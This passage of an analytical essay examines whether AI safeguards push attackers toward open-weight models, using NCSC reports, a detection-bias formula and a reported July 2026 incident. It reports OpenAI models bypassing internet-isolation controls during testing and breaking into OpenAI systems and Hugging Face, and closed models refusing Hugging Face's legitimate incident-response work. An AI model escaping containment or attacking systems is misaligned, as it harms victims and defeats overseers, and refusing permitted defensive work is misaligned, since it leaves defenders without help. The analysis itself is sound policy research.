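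Saxe expects more gradual and less visible harm. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that open-weight models let attackers look for unknown flaws "in the shadows", and that fine-tuned versions, which would be derivatives in the strict sense, could run long romance and investment scams with very little human supervision. If Saxe is right, these derivatives could do a lot of harm without causing the kind of public catastrophe Lambert was looking for.

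### Cheap open models and resold access

Three weeks later, the NCSC supplied some of the missing evidence. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security companies were also tracking the increase.

The attackers were using automated hacking frameworks, software that directs an AI model through an attack. Its makers had intended it for authorised security testing. One framework was reportedly used to attack the European Commission. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said that attackers combined these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which other software sends requests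 to a hosted model.

This is the strongest official evidence that real attackers use open-weight models. The rise began soon after GLM-5.3's release and fits Lambert's forecast of an acceleration. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave a typical attacker no new capability. The two British statements are therefore compatible, since attackers could be using AI to exploit old weaknesses more often without yet exploiting many of the newly discovered ones.

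The NCSC's wording gives only limited support to displacement, though. An attacker might choose an open model because it is cheap, and the NCSC lists cost among the attractions. In the British tests described earlier, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a seventieth as much per network run as Claude Opus. At that price difference, many attackers would choose the open model even if Opus had no safeguards. An "open model" may also be the developer's original rather than an altered copy, especially as testers had found GLM-5.3's refusals easy to get round.

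Resold access is different because the attacker is still using the flagship. A reseller opens accounts and sells access to them to people who can't or don't want to buy from the company directly. The model's refusals and any filters on the traffic still apply, but the check on the customer's identity fails. A ban may close the reseller's account while the buyer moves to another one.

In the worked example, a banned user who returns through a reseller has not moved to a derivative, so treating everyone who loses an account as displaced would overstate d. If the model then helps that user, the attempt counts as one that got past the safeguards. Resold access also gives companies a reason to improve their monitoring of hosted models, because it shows that some attackers will pay and go to some trouble to keep using them.

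### The Hugging Face breach

The clearest record of someone moving from a flagship to an open-weight model involves a victim of hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and attacked some of OpenAI's own internal systems. They then broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the models responsible included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

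Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the attack from the victim's side. The intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the site's dataset-processing software. It then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of internal computers, carrying out thousands of separate actions. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The company found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets, but saw no sign of tampering with public models.

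That first account described the attack as the work of an autonomous agent system that spread through the network over a weekend. According to breached.company, a site that covers security incidents, later investigations found that more than one agent was involved and that the attack extended beyond a weekend. The later accounts came from OpenAI, Hugging Face, the software company JFrog, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which investigated together without payment.

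To work out what had happened, Hugging Face wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events. This meant sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the closed models it tried first blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face said had "refused a large part of that work".

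Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days.

Every step of one user's displacement is on record. Hugging Face tried a flagship model, was refused, switched to an open-weight model and got what it needed. But it was trying to repair damage from an attack, and the model it switched to was an original release from Z.ai, not an altered copy. The attack came from closed models in their developer's own test environment, one of them unreleased. It is therefore not an example of the danger that critics see in less-governed derivatives.

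Fable's refusals are unsurprising, given how cautiously Anthropic had set its classifiers. The refusals from Opus are more informative because Opus is Fable 5's fallback, so both models could refuse a defender in Hugging Face's position.

Hugging Face explicitly said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an attack happens. Running the model themselves would also keep stolen credentials and attackers' data from leaving their systems. That advantage would have existed even if Claude had answered every request, so some security teams would have chosen an open-weight model anyway.

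David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, drew the opposite lesson from the incident. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He wrote on social media that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. He was arguing against new limits on open-weight models, and his post is weaker evidence than a company's report on its own breach. Moonshot did not plan to publish Kimi K3's weights until later that month, so the user had probably moved from one hosted service to another.

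His argument also assumes that what is true of defenders is true of attackers. Loosening safeguards would help a company in Hugging Face's position, but it would also help attackers who now give up or settle for a weaker model. The bugs and the breach provide no evidence of how many such attackers there are.

Trusted access is a narrower remedy. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence. That should prevent a repeat for Hugging Face with OpenAI's models. It does less for a small firm that has never applied and needs immediate help with a break-in.

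OpenAI also tightened the security of its testing environment, which it expects to slow its research, and increased its monitoring of its models' written reasoning. In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran mentioned the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The act would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. That requirement suits an accident involving closed models, but a developer couldn't throttle a copy of GLM-5.3 on someone else's computer.

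### What the records miss

When Hugging Face published its first account, it had a detailed log of the attack but couldn't tell which model was behind it. It thought the attacker might have bypassed a hosted model's safeguards or used an unrestricted open-weight model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered the connection. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

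The public knows which models carried out this attack because the company running them kept records, investigated and reported the attack. A criminal with a downloaded model would do none of those things. The espionage campaign became public in a similar way, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. Records of misuse therefore overrepresent hosted models relative to downloaded ones, which is known as detection bias.

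A simple formula shows how large the effect could be. Let h be the number of attacks that use hosted models and o the number that use downloaded ones. Let r_h and r_o be the shares of each for which somebody publicly identifies the model. The downloaded models' share of the public record is then

s = o·r_o / (o·r_o + h·r_h)

Suppose, hypothetically, that attackers carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with downloaded ones, and that the public learns which model was used in 20 per cent of the hosted cases but only 1 per cent of the downloaded ones. The public record would then contain 20 attacks with hosted models and one with a downloaded model. Downloaded models would account for less than 5 per cent of the recorded attacks, even though they were used in half of all attacks.

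Now suppose that stricter safeguards lead half of the attackers using hosted models to switch to downloaded ones. There are still 200 attacks, but the record now contains ten with hosted models and, on average, 1.5 with downloaded ones. The company sees misuse of its flagship fall by half and may reasonably think that its safeguards have worked. If every attacker using hosted models switched, the company's figures would show no misuse of its flagship, but there would still be 200 attacks.

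This weakens Lambert's point that most known attacks involve closed models. The point may be true, but the public record would probably look much the same if it were false. The missing cases also do not prove that misuse has moved.

Other biases instead make safeguard-removed models look more prominent in misuse than they are. Their publishers advertise them openly, and people recommend them on forums that researchers can read, while a criminal who gets what he wants from a mainstream chatbot has little reason to post about it. Security companies and AI developers also choose which cases to publicise. A firm that sells protection against unguarded models has a reason to look for them, and so does a developer that competes with open-weight rivals.

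Records of refused users are also biased. A security team that a flagship model refuses to help can complain publicly, and may get better access as a result, while a ransomware gang won't disclose which model it tried next. This difference alone would make most known cases of displacement involve legitimate users, whatever their true share.

### Data that would measure displacement

Better evidence would have to start with crimes or offenders instead of a company's logs. When police seize computers in fraud, hacking or abuse cases, they could record which models they find and which hosted services the suspect had used. They would need to do this for every case of a given type, or for a random sample, and not only when they already suspect AI was used. Dated files and chat histories might show whether a hosted service refused the suspect before they downloaded a model. Offenders who get caught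 are probably less careful than those who don't, but the sample wouldn't depend on which model they used.

If AI companies shared account details and technical traces of the users they ban, under privacy rules, they could count how many reappear on other hosted services, including those that run open-weight models. This would give a minimum figure for movement between models, since it would miss anyone who had switched to running a model on a private computer. The shared data would also help distinguish people who switch models from those who return to the same one through a reseller.

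Equivalent records for legitimate users would be much easier to collect. Companies could ask people applying for trusted access which requests a model had refused and what they used instead. The answers would show how much defensive work safeguards push to other models, and to which ones, but would reveal nothing about criminals.

To show that safeguards push users to less-governed models, researchers need a comparison, as when criminologists compare a street that gets new lighting with a similar one that doesn't. Fable 5, a flagship model, was suspended almost overnight in June 2026 and came back weeks later. This is a weak natural experiment because everyone lost access, including the great majority with no harmful purpose, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the same month. A rise in downloads of open-weight models could have come from either event.

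Introducing new safeguards in stages would be more useful. A company could apply a new filter for scam messages in some countries a few weeks before others, then compare both reported scam losses and the number of blocked requests. If blocked requests rose but losses stayed the same, scammers had probably moved elsewhere or found a way round the filter. If losses fell, the filter had done some good even if some scammers had moved. Police and banks would have to count losses the same way in every country, and few companies would want to run such a trial for anything as dangerous as biological weapons.
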